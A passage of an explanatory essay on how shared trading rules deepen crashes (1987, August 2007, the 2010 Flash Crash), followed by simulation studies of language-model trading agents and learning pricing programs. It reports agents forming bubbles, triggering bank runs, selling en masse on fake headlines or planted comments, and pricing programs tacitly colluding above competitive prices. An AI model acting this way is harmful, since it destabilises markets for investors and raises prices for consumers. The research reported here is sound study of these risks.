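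But such a fund is still exposed to other funds with the same positions. If one of them suddenly needs cash, it sells the shares it owns, which lowers their price, and buys back the shares it has shorted, which raises theirs. Every fund with similar positions then loses on both groups, even if the market index hasn't moved. Some of those funds will limit their losses by reducing their own positions, using the same trades.

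Khandani and Lo (2007) argue in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that this happened in the week of August 6. Funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-neutral strategy that each day buys the previous day's worst-performing American shares and shorts the best. The third column below shows the result for a fund with leverage of 8 to 1, which holds $4 of shares and shorts another $4 for each dollar of its own. That multiplies the simulated returns by four.

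| Date | Simulated return | With leverage of 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16 percent | −4.64 percent | +0.62 percent |
| August 8 | −2.83 percent | −11.32 percent | +1.44 percent |
| August 9 | −2.86 percent | −11.44 percent | −2.95 percent |
| August 10 | +5.92 percent | +23.68 percent | +0.04 percent |

A leveraged fund that kept its positions would have lost 27.4 percent of its starting capital in three days and regained 23.7 percent on the fourth. If it had halved its positions on Thursday night, it would have regained only about 11.8 percent. A careful manager cuts risk after a loss of that size, but here doing so locked in the loss and added to everyone else's losses. Newspapers reported that well-known funds had lost between 5 and 30 percent so far that month.

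The funds had made themselves vulnerable over several years. As more money went into these strategies, they became less profitable. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57 percent a day before trading costs in 1998, but 0.13 percent in 2007. To match its 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to about 9:1. Each fund that borrowed more could keep its investors happy, but the funds' combined positions grew until one fund's hurried exit could hurt the rest. Commercial software for building portfolios may also have made their holdings more alike.

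Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. They had no records from the funds and never identified the first seller. They suspect that a large firm sold its shares to cover losses on mortgage investments. In a follow-up using transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs of a short burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also concluded that market-makers temporarily withdrew money starting on August 8, so the funds may have found fewer buyers when they most needed them.

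### May 6, 2010: mistaking volume for buyers

On the afternoon of the "Flash Crash", American share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company in Kansas City began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it was keeping. Its program could sell at any price, as long as its sales stayed within 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute.

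The program used trading volume to estimate how many contracts the market could absorb. This usually works well, because a busy market tends to have many buyers.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second. They limit how much they hold, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At nine percent of volume, those trades alone would have allowed the fund's program to sell 2,430 contracts, about twelve times as many as the firms had added. The program finished its order in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken five hours.

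Buy orders for the futures shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. According to early figures from the SEC (2010), the American stock market regulator, the futures were 4.4 percent below the previous day's close at 2:40 and 9.2 percent below it at their lowest point a few minutes later. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and by 3:00 the futures were down 5.1 percent.

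The high-frequency traders didn't intend their volume to mislead anyone, and the fund didn't want to sell at the bottom. Of the three episodes, this one matches Manheim's definition most closely, because trades that the metric's user probably didn't foresee caused the metric to stop tracking its goal.

It is less clear how much the fund's order mattered. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written jointly with the futures regulator, gave it a central role. But the fund's sales made up only about 7 percent of trading in the contract while prices were falling. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time prices hit bottom, and it sold the rest, more than half of its order, as they recovered. The order could still have started the fall, because the same sales push prices down further when there are fewer buyers, but its size alone doesn't explain the crash.

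High-frequency traders don't bear all the blame either. Leland's Foresight review cites a working paper by researchers with access to the futures regulator's data. They found that these firms and other intermediaries absorbed, on balance, only 2,600 of the 31,000 contracts that longer-term investors sold during the crash. The intermediaries were never going to hold the rest, and the investors who might have bought them took several minutes to arrive. The working paper suggests that some of these investors couldn't tell whether the fall reflected bad economic news or a temporary shortage of buyers. Gennotte and Leland explain the 1987 crash the same way.

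The structure of the stock market made the crash worse. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out in its own account that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after futures prices had started to rise. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in these shares, and orders moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Accenture shares, which had been trading at about $40, briefly sold for one cent. A similar selling rule might have done less damage in a less fragmented market.

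In April 2015, American prosecutors accused a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had posted large sell orders in the same futures on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. According to the government's complaint, he switched off his program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Even if his orders did scare away buyers, he was trying to profit from small price movements. As with the sellers who buy fake reviews, his deliberate manipulation doesn't show that anybody planned the combined result.

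### Risk that the traders create themselves

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call the danger in these episodes endogenous risk, meaning risk that comes from the responses of people in a market rather than from an outside event such as a drought or a war. They compare it to the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in June 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and because they did so at the same time, they made the bridge sway more.

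Danielsson, Shin and their co-authors have long warned that rules meant to protect individual banks can cause such crashes. One such rule limits a bank's value at risk, the estimated loss it should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 90, so its owners' equity is 10. It estimates that its assets could lose 10 percent on a very bad day, so its value at risk is also 10. Under the rule, value at risk must not exceed equity. Now the price of the bank's assets falls by 1 percent.

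| Step | Assets | Debt | Equity | Value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Prices fall 1 percent | 99 | 90 | 9 | 9.9 |
| The bank sells 9 and repays debt | 90 | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| Prices fall another 0.5 percent | 89.55 | 81 | 8.55 | 8.96 |
| The bank sells 4.05 and repays debt | 85.5 | 76.95 | 8.55 | 8.55 |

A bank that did this alone would be safer after the first sale, because its trade would hardly affect the price. But suppose ten identical banks sell 9 each, and their combined sales of 90 cause the second fall of 0.5 percent, so they all have to sell again. If later sales move the price at the same rate, each round is smaller than the last, and the feedback multiplier created by the safety rule turns the original fall of 1 percent into a fall of about 1.9 percent.

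The spiral gets stronger if the banks also raise their estimates of risk. Suppose after the second fall they decide a very bad day could cost 12 percent instead of 10. Equity of 8.55 then supports assets of only 71.25, so each bank must sell 18.3 instead of 4.05. The banks estimate risk from recent price movements, and their own sales caused some of those movements.

When prices rise, the same rule lets banks buy more. If prices had risen by 1 percent at the start, each bank's equity would have grown to 11 and it could have held assets of 110. Buying more would push prices higher and might make the market look even safer. Leland notes that before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, high leverage did not breach banks' value-at-risk norms as long as the banks believed risks were low.

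Lenders can start a similar spiral. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe how dealers who lose money trade less, which makes it harder for everyone to buy and sell. Lenders may then demand larger deposits, known as margins, against the dealers' positions. This leaves the dealers with less money to trade, so they trade even less.

A bank with too much debt can fail on its own, so none of this means that banks would be safer without limits. The trouble comes when many banks reach their limit at once. If each bank in the example had started with equity of 11 and debt of 89, the first fall would have left it with equity of 10 and a value at risk of 9.9, so none would have had to sell.

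### News, or the rules?

The best evidence against blaming shared trading rules for the 1987 crash comes from outside the United States. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20 percent that month. In local currencies, the American market had the fifth smallest fall. Several Asian markets crashed before New York opened on October 19, and countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had usually moved with world markets.

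Roll's figures make it very hard to argue that American portfolio insurance caused a worldwide crash by itself. They are weaker evidence on whether it deepened the fall in New York, because twenty-three markets are a small sample and countries with computer-directed trading differed in many other ways. Many of the markets that crashed on October 19 had already fallen in the second half of the previous week, while the insurers were selling in America. The Task Force never claimed that portfolio insurance started the fall.

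Other researchers put more weight on ordinary fear. *Revisiting the October 1987 Crash* (Wigmore, 1998) describes panic selling by the public, foreigners and institutions in response to high share prices, rising interest rates, the takeover bill and international policy disputes. But Wigmore also says portfolio insurance overwhelmed the stock exchange's dealers, so the two explanations are compatible.

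Estimates of the insurers' share of futures trading differ less than they seem. The Task Force put it at over 40 percent on October 19, while *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* gives 12 to 24 percent. The Task Force left out trades by the exchange's own market-makers. Including those trades brings the insurers' share to 21 percent, or 34,500 of the day's 162,000 contracts.

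At 12:15 p.m. the next day, October 20, the futures exchange suspended trading, which shut most of the portfolio insurers out of the market. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. These moves fit the view that the insurers' selling was holding prices down. But the suspension also removed a cheap alternative to buying shares and hid a very low futures price that had been frightening investors, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the insurers' absence.

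Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) estimated how far prices should fall when investors sell a given amount. They found that the 1987 crash was about as large as expected from the quantity sold. If so, forced selling could account for most of the fall, even if investors didn't mistake it for bad news. In the 2010 crash, prices temporarily fell further than predicted, which they attributed to the speed of the selling.

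News is the weakest explanation for the losses of August 2007. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days, and the simulated strategy recovered most of its losses on the fourth, which would be odd if investors had learned something lasting about hundreds of companies. Khandani and Lo also simulated the same strategy through August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million in one day. The strategy made money on both days. Khandani and Lo suggest that trouble in the bond market did not force share-trading funds to all sell the same shares in 1998 because fewer firms combined bond trading with this kind of share trading, and because the funds managed less money and had borrowed less.

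## Will AI trading agents act alike and deepen a crash?

AI trading agents could make a crash worse. In simulations, the main cause is the familiar problem of many agents selling automatically at the same moment. An AI trading agent is a program that reads market news, decides what to buy or sell, and places the order itself. Most new ones run on a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

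AI trading agents might trade alike for three reasons. They may copy other traders. They may run on the same model, or on models that reason alike, and draw the same conclusion from the same news. Or they may follow the same automatic risk rule, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, persuading investment platforms to use models from ten AI companies instead of two won't help much if every agent sells after a 15 percent loss.

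### Copying other traders

Economists say that investors herd when they ignore their own information and follow everyone else. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a 2009 herding experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Each trader gets a private clue about what an asset is worth and can see how the market has moved. Depending on the version, the models acted on their own clue 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models disregarded the clue because of what others had done in 0 to 9 percent of their decisions, and in those cases they traded against the trend. The professionals disregarded it for that reason about 20 percent of the time.

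The models were too independent. Other people's trades carry information, so following them is sometimes profitable, but the models mostly failed to do so when it was. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed others more often in those cases, though still less often than they should have. A firm that puts its own money behind an agent would probably give it similar guidance. The results also depended on wording. When a red signal meant that the asset was probably valuable and a green one meant that it probably wasn't, the models made very few rational choices.

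All four models are now old, and the experiment tests only one way that agents can act alike. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave out the case in which many traders' private information is the same. If a thousand agents get their private information from the same model reading the same article, they can ignore one another and still place the same order.

Models that don't copy others can still chase prices, for example by buying only because the price rose yesterday, regardless of what other traders know. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found little of this. In a type of market where people usually create bubbles, its language models mostly traded close to the asset's true value. Two experiments from April 2026 tested more models and got much more mixed results.

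Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, set up an auction in which 20 copies of one model traded shares for 20 rounds. Each round, a share paid an average dividend of 0.70 and cash earned 5 percent interest. A share was worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash also earns 0.70 a round. With DeepSeek V3, the price stayed very close to 14. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini, it was typically more than 10 away from 14. With the newer Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was typically about 0.2, so results from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

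Across the 14 models, agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they traded on their forecasts more readily than human investors usually do. During bubbles, they more often wrote that the share was overpriced and that they planned to sell it later. Ouyang and Sui shrank the bubbles by telling every agent to focus on the share's value, and enlarged them by telling every agent to follow the trend. A widely used prompt could therefore calm a market or unsettle it.

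Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which six agents only make forecasts, and the forecasts set the price:

today's price = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 200, the price is 203/1.05, or about 193. Agents earn more for accurate forecasts, and a wrong forecast is nearly accurate when the others share it. Five of the 15 models produced bubbles in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Three others forecast 60 or very close to it.

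When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. The steadier models behaved differently in mixed markets. Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 when it traded with its own copies, but in a market with five trend-following Qwen3-14B agents, it predicted their forecasts and joined the trend. It earned 535.5 points a period against their 387.9, and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also joined the trend, but more cautiously, and dampened the swings. A regulator who tested Gemini-3-Flash only with its own copies would have missed its trend-following.

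### Leaving because others might leave

A run on a fund or a bank doesn't require investors to copy one another either. They may withdraw because they expect others to. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Each investor who does so receives 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it, so early withdrawals hurt those who stay.

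Suppose the fund's investments will pay 1.2 for each unit. If nobody leaves, staying earns 1.2, more than the 1 from leaving. But if the 29 others leave, the fund has to sell 29 × 1.25 = 36.25 of its 50 units. That leaves 13.75 units for 21 investors, or about 0.65 each, so staying earns only 0.65 × 1.2 = 0.79. An investor therefore does better to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave.

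Anand and colleagues compared language-model agents with Q-learning agents, which are simpler programs that try each action many times and keep a running score of how well it pays. The Q-learning agents all stayed in the fund when its prospects were above a certain level and all left when they were below it. Some language-model agents stayed while others left. All were copies of DeepSeek R1 with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero, but they made different guesses about what the others would do, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee the same action. When each agent received a slightly different private signal about the fund, their guesses and decisions became more alike.

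In another version of the game, the fund pays 2 with some probability and otherwise nothing. If that probability is 0.7 and nobody else leaves, staying is worth 1.4 on average. The Q-learning agents withdrew far too much, because an agent that happens to lose everything a few times lowers its score for staying, chooses it less often and may never learn that it was the better choice. The language models calculated the average and were mostly unaffected.

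Language models did worse in a longer bank-run game. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, gave 15 language-model depositors 12 rounds to stay or withdraw. The depositors couldn't communicate and saw only the bank's overall finances from the previous round. Nobody told them to cause trouble, yet the bank failed in 77 percent of simulations across seven models, and every time with four of them. In a similar game about lenders who can renew a loan or demand repayment, 83 percent of simulations ended in default. When depositors could form a coalition that locked in its members' money, the bank failure rate dropped to 26 percent.

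Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that the depositors' decisions determined whether it survived, which means the 77 percent figure is not a forecast for real banks. The study also had no human comparison group. But the depositors met Manheim's definition of accidental steering, because each acted to protect itself and together they usually made a bank fail that could have paid them all.

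### Sharing a model

If many traders make unrelated mistakes, some buy too much, others sell too much, and most of the mistakes cancel out. Mistakes in common don't cancel. Suppose each of N traders' mistakes has variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders' mistakes is ρ. The variance of their average mistake is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding traders shrinks the second part towards zero, but leaves the first part as it was.

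Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated ρ for seven language models. They gave each model 64 trading situations that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, recent trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trade that the gap could explain and compared what was left. A single model's leftover trading had a variance of 0.021. Averaging across more models could remove only about half of this variance, leaving at least 0.010.

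More capable models were also more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several companies may give less variety than it seems to. But the evidence for this is thin, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, and one unusual model affects six of them. The leftover trading also isn't all error, since two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's opinion will look correlated too.

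*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) converts this kind of correlation into an effective number of independent decision-makers. This is the number of independent investors whose average view would vary as much as the average view of millions of clients advised by AI agents. Kohli calculates it from three numbers and gets about 2.0 for today's consumer chatbots.

H is the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same AI provider. It equals the sum of the providers' squared market shares. In September 2026 the largest provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use, and the next four had 10.9, 5.9, 1.8 and 1.0 percent. These shares give an H of about 0.66, of which the largest provider contributes 0.648.

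The next number is the share of a model's view that all providers' models have in common. Kohli takes its value, 0.48, from Ross and colleagues. The last number is the share of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances. Kohli sets it at 0.4, and the model supplies the other 0.6.

Now take two clients at random. The part of the view that all models share, 0.48, is the same for both. The remaining 0.52 is the same only if they use the same provider, which has a probability of 0.66. The correlation between their views is therefore

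0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

With very many clients, the variance of their average view is 0.49 times that of a single view. Averaging the views of n independent investors would reduce the variance to 1/n of a single view's, so the clients are equivalent to 1/0.49, or about 2.0, independent investors.

| Providers | Personal share of each view | Effective number of investors |
|---|---|---|
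| Consumer chatbots (H = 0.66) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Services for businesses (H = 0.28) | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Endless equal providers (H = 0) | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Consumer chatbots (H = 0.66) | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Consumer chatbots (H = 0.66) | 0.8 | 6.1 |

The last two rows show how much the result of Kohli's formula changes with other values of the personal share. Kohli gives no measurement to support the value of 0.4. The market shares also cover all chatbot use, and investors may choose different chatbots from other users, so 2.0 is a rough illustration. It is safer to conclude that correlated models are worth far fewer independent ones, which other research supports. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

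Agreement isn't always harmful, because agents can agree on the right price. When Ross and colleagues let language models trade a single asset, prices followed its true value more closely as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, less often than if it had chosen at random.

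The comments in this test all told the agents to trade on the lower value, so part of the result reflects obedience to those instructions. Real news is also rarely so unanimous. But a false story that many agents read and believe could have a similar effect for a while.

### Sharing a selling rule

In a market with one asset, agents who share a pessimistic view can only sell it. Real investors can sell one stock and buy another. Suppose a million agents using the same model come to prefer Ford to General Motors. They sell General Motors and buy Ford, so the two prices move apart, but the market as a whole hardly changes. If a risk rule instead requires these agents to cut their holdings, they sell both stocks.

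Kohli tested this with a simulation based on the real returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, agents manage 5 percent of the market. Half of them follow a volatility target, which reduces their holdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten follow a drawdown rule, which halves their holdings after a loss of 15 percent. Clients also consult their agents more often after big market moves.

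Kohli then measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down over five days, and reported the fall that was exceeded in only one five-day period in a hundred. This "tail liquidation" was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. It did not grow when more agents used the same provider, and it was unchanged or slightly smaller when they all did.

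The agents' speed did matter. Kohli compared them with an older type of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents caused roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail liquidation, although the margins of error are wide.

Feedback mattered surprisingly little. Kohli uses the same multiplier as the earlier example of firms that sell when prices fall, 1/(1 − g), but g stays small in the simulation because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Even in a version without this diminishing effect, where all agents followed a risk rule and managed up to 20 percent of the market, g reached only 0.06, which turns a 1 percent fall into a 1.06 percent fall. Tail liquidation in that version was still 10.5 percent. Most of the damage seems to come from agents reacting at once to the same rise in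 volatility, before they can react to one another.

The result for shared models depends on what the models disagree about. Kohli's agents mostly rate shares relative to one another. If a false report lowers their ratings of shares in general, they all sell. In one test, a five-day error of this kind pushed the market down by about 1.2 percent when it reached every provider, regardless of how many there were. The fall was 1.05 percent when the error reached only the dominant provider, with 80 percent of the agents, and 0.19 percent when it reached only one of ten equal providers. Having many providers therefore protects the market when one of them fails, but not when bad information reaches them all.

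Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put much more weight on the risk from a shared model. They argue mathematically that this risk remains however many agents use the model, that monitoring can't remove it, and that dependence on any single model should be limited in advance. Their numbers are only illustrative. They disagree with Kohli less than it appears, because they are mainly concerned with faults that spread through a common model, and Kohli also finds that concentration makes those faults worse. Kohli objects to treating provider diversity as a protection against ordinary market-wide selling.

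### Remedies that worked in the simulation

Kohli compared several remedies in pairs of simulations with the same market, clients and opinions, so that only the remedy differed.

| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| More personal advice (personal share of 0.8) | +6 percent |
| A lot of random noise in each agent's opinions | +12 percent |
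| Spreading each trade over five days | −24 percent |
| A cap on agents' total trading on busy days | −35 percent |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52 percent |
| The last three together | −63 percent |

Spreading out the settings works because clients no longer sell on the same day. Suppose a hundred clients all have a rule to sell after a 15 percent loss. If their limits instead range from 10 to 20 percent, everyone still has protection, but the sales happen gradually. Random noise backfires because agents keep reversing their decisions, which multiplies their trades and costs their clients money.

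The best remedy depends on the rule. For volatility targets, varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65 percent, and slower trading cut it by 19 percent. For drawdown rules, slower trading cut it by 34 percent, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15 percent loss at different times, so varying the settings could do less to spread out their selling.

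Combining slower trades with varied settings had no measurable cost to clients and reduced tail liquidation by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. It also meant that the cap on trading took effect on only 0.7 percent of days, compared with 14.6 percent when the cap was used alone.

Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents managing 10 percent of the market. In 2020, when the pandemic began, they would have added about 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7 percent. With the three remedies, they would have added about 2.5 points, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. In the 2008 replay, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached it. Automatic selling seems most dangerous in a fast crash, when there is no time to buy back.

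Wang and Saxena also found that agents could deepen a fast crash. They recorded how three real language models traded one holding, then had hundreds of agents make the same decisions in a simulated market. With no attacker or false news in the simulation, a crash the size of the one in 2010 lowered prices by 9.2 percent, and adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell increased the drop to 17.3 percent.

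False news triggered selling even more reliably. All three models sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading a fake press release that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In the simulated market, one headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. American exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares when the price moves too far, but this safeguard did not activate in any of the 300 runs with a false headline.

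Two controls removed both effects: an automatic halt that doesn't wait for the language model, and strict loss limits outside the model. This need not contradict Kohli, whose agents caused trouble by responding to losses, because the effect of a loss limit depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. A limit that stops the agent from trading takes a seller out of a falling market. But if thousands of agents have the same limit and it makes them sell everything, they push prices down further, as portfolio insurance did.

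### From simulated markets to real money

Simulations can't settle how much real AI agents would deepen a crash, because that depends on who buys when the agents sell. Kohli models all other investors with a formula for how prices respond to trades, and the markets of Ouyang and Sui contain no people. Real investors might notice the forced selling and buy cheaply, or they might sell first and make the fall worse, as some did in 1987. Kohli's agents also follow programmed rules, and language models may act alike in ways those rules leave out.

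The number of agents in a simulation can mislead, because the danger they pose depends on how large their orders are compared with everyone else's. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, an American trading app, had more than 150,000 accounts run by AI agents by September 2026. That count doesn't measure how much money the agents control or how many of them would sell at once. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62 percent had used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22 percent used them to help with portfolio decisions. Using a chatbot for research is also very different from letting it trade. Kohli assumes that the agents' share of the market is between 1 and 15 percent, because large-scale data on their trading do not yet exist.

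The Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the head of the SEC about AI agents on registered brokerages, including whether the agents would herd or make correlated trades.

Developers can copy published designs for AI trading agents, and the safeguards missing from those designs give some reason for concern. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, and none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. The code for seven of them is public, and none of it enforces a limit on losses or on the size of a holding independently of the model. Commercial products may well have better controls, but the most popular of these academic designs has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub,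 so many developers have at least seen it.

Ordinary market statistics probably won't give much warning. In one of Kohli's simulated decades, annual volatility was 19.5 percent without agents and 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market. The agents' combined trades were much more informative. Kohli built an index from those trades, public prices and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices, and tested it on 240 simulated economies with different settings. Measured in the first half of each simulation, the index explained 56 percent of the differences in tail liquidation in the second half, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. A supervisor would need only the total, so investment platforms could report the sum of their clients' trades, with a little random noise added to hide what any one client had bought or sold.

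## Can pricing and trading software keep competition weak without an agreement?

Pricing programs that learn from their own profits can end up charging well above the competitive price, even without communicating or being told to cooperate. Economists call this tacit collusion, though some reserve the term for cases where each firm keeps its price high because its rivals would retaliate against a cut. The two booksellers of 2011 also pushed up a price without planning to, but they were unlikely to sell at that price. Learning programs keep using prices that have earned money, so their high prices can last.

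### How two programs learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration. It simulates two firms that sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously in each period. Each firm chooses from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. When both charge the competitive price, neither can earn more that period by changing its price alone.

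Each firm's program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every situation it keeps a score for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which makes 3,375 scores. A score estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

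Here α (alpha) is the speed of learning and δ (delta) is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9 and the old score is 10. If the firm earns 2 and the best score in its next situation is also 10, the new score is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (2 + 9) = 10.15. This way of updating scores is called Q-learning, and the simpler investors in the mutual fund simulation use it too. The programs begin by choosing prices at random, then do so less and less often, until each program almost always charges the price with the highest score.

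Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0 percent, the competitive level, to 100 percent, the monopoly level. The programs reached 85 percent in the main case, and 70 to 90 percent depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. The figure was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In one common case, where both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by lowering its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Both programs then raised their prices step by step, and the price war was usually over within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time, and cost the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its long-run profit on average.

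The programs behaved more competitively when retaliation couldn't work. When they put little weight on the future (a δ of 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse list of prices could account for 12 percentage points of that. The gain was also modest when they had no memory of past prices and so couldn't respond to a cut.

### Retaliation, or unfinished learning?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined trained programs of this kind with the learning switched off. They also found high prices, but concluded that retaliation doesn't explain them. In their tests, retaliation deterred only a price cut that no profit-maximising firm would choose. Other cuts would have raised profit, but the programs never made them. Any missed profit was probably small in the 2020 experiment, where switching to the best possible response would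 have raised the average program's profit by only 0.2 percent. But if a well-chosen cut raises profit at all, the threat of retaliation can't explain the high prices.

The alternative explanation is that the programs stop experimenting too soon. A program may try a low price a few times while its rival is still choosing at random, score it poorly and never try it again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any number of Q-learning firms lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which programs that experimented enough did not collude. It also notes that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. However, according to *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), a few studies have found high prices with more modern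 learning methods, so the problem may not be limited to Q-learning.

Training time is a more practical objection. At a middling setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take eight years, although profits began to rise much earlier. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then compete against a rival it had never trained with. When the researchers paired programs from different simulations, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

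### What happened at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the gap between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. They couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

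A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted. A brand's headquarters is less likely to be responding to conditions at one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but the effect depended on neighbouring stations.

| Local market | Effect on margins |
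|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40 percent higher than with no adopters |

These differences suggest that the software didn't raise prices just by forecasting demand better. Better forecasts could also help a station with no local rivals charge more when drivers will pay more, but such stations' margins didn't rise. In markets where every station adopted the software, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to follow a price rise.

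A rival's quick response can be enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €50 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 800 litres an hour, earning €64. Once the other matches the cut, both sell 500 litres an hour again and earn €40. If the rival takes ten hours to respond and prices then stay low for five hours, the first station earns €140 more than it would have without the cut, then €50 less. If the rival responds in six minutes, the extra earnings shrink to €1.40 while the later loss is still €50, so the first station would earn more by keeping its original price.

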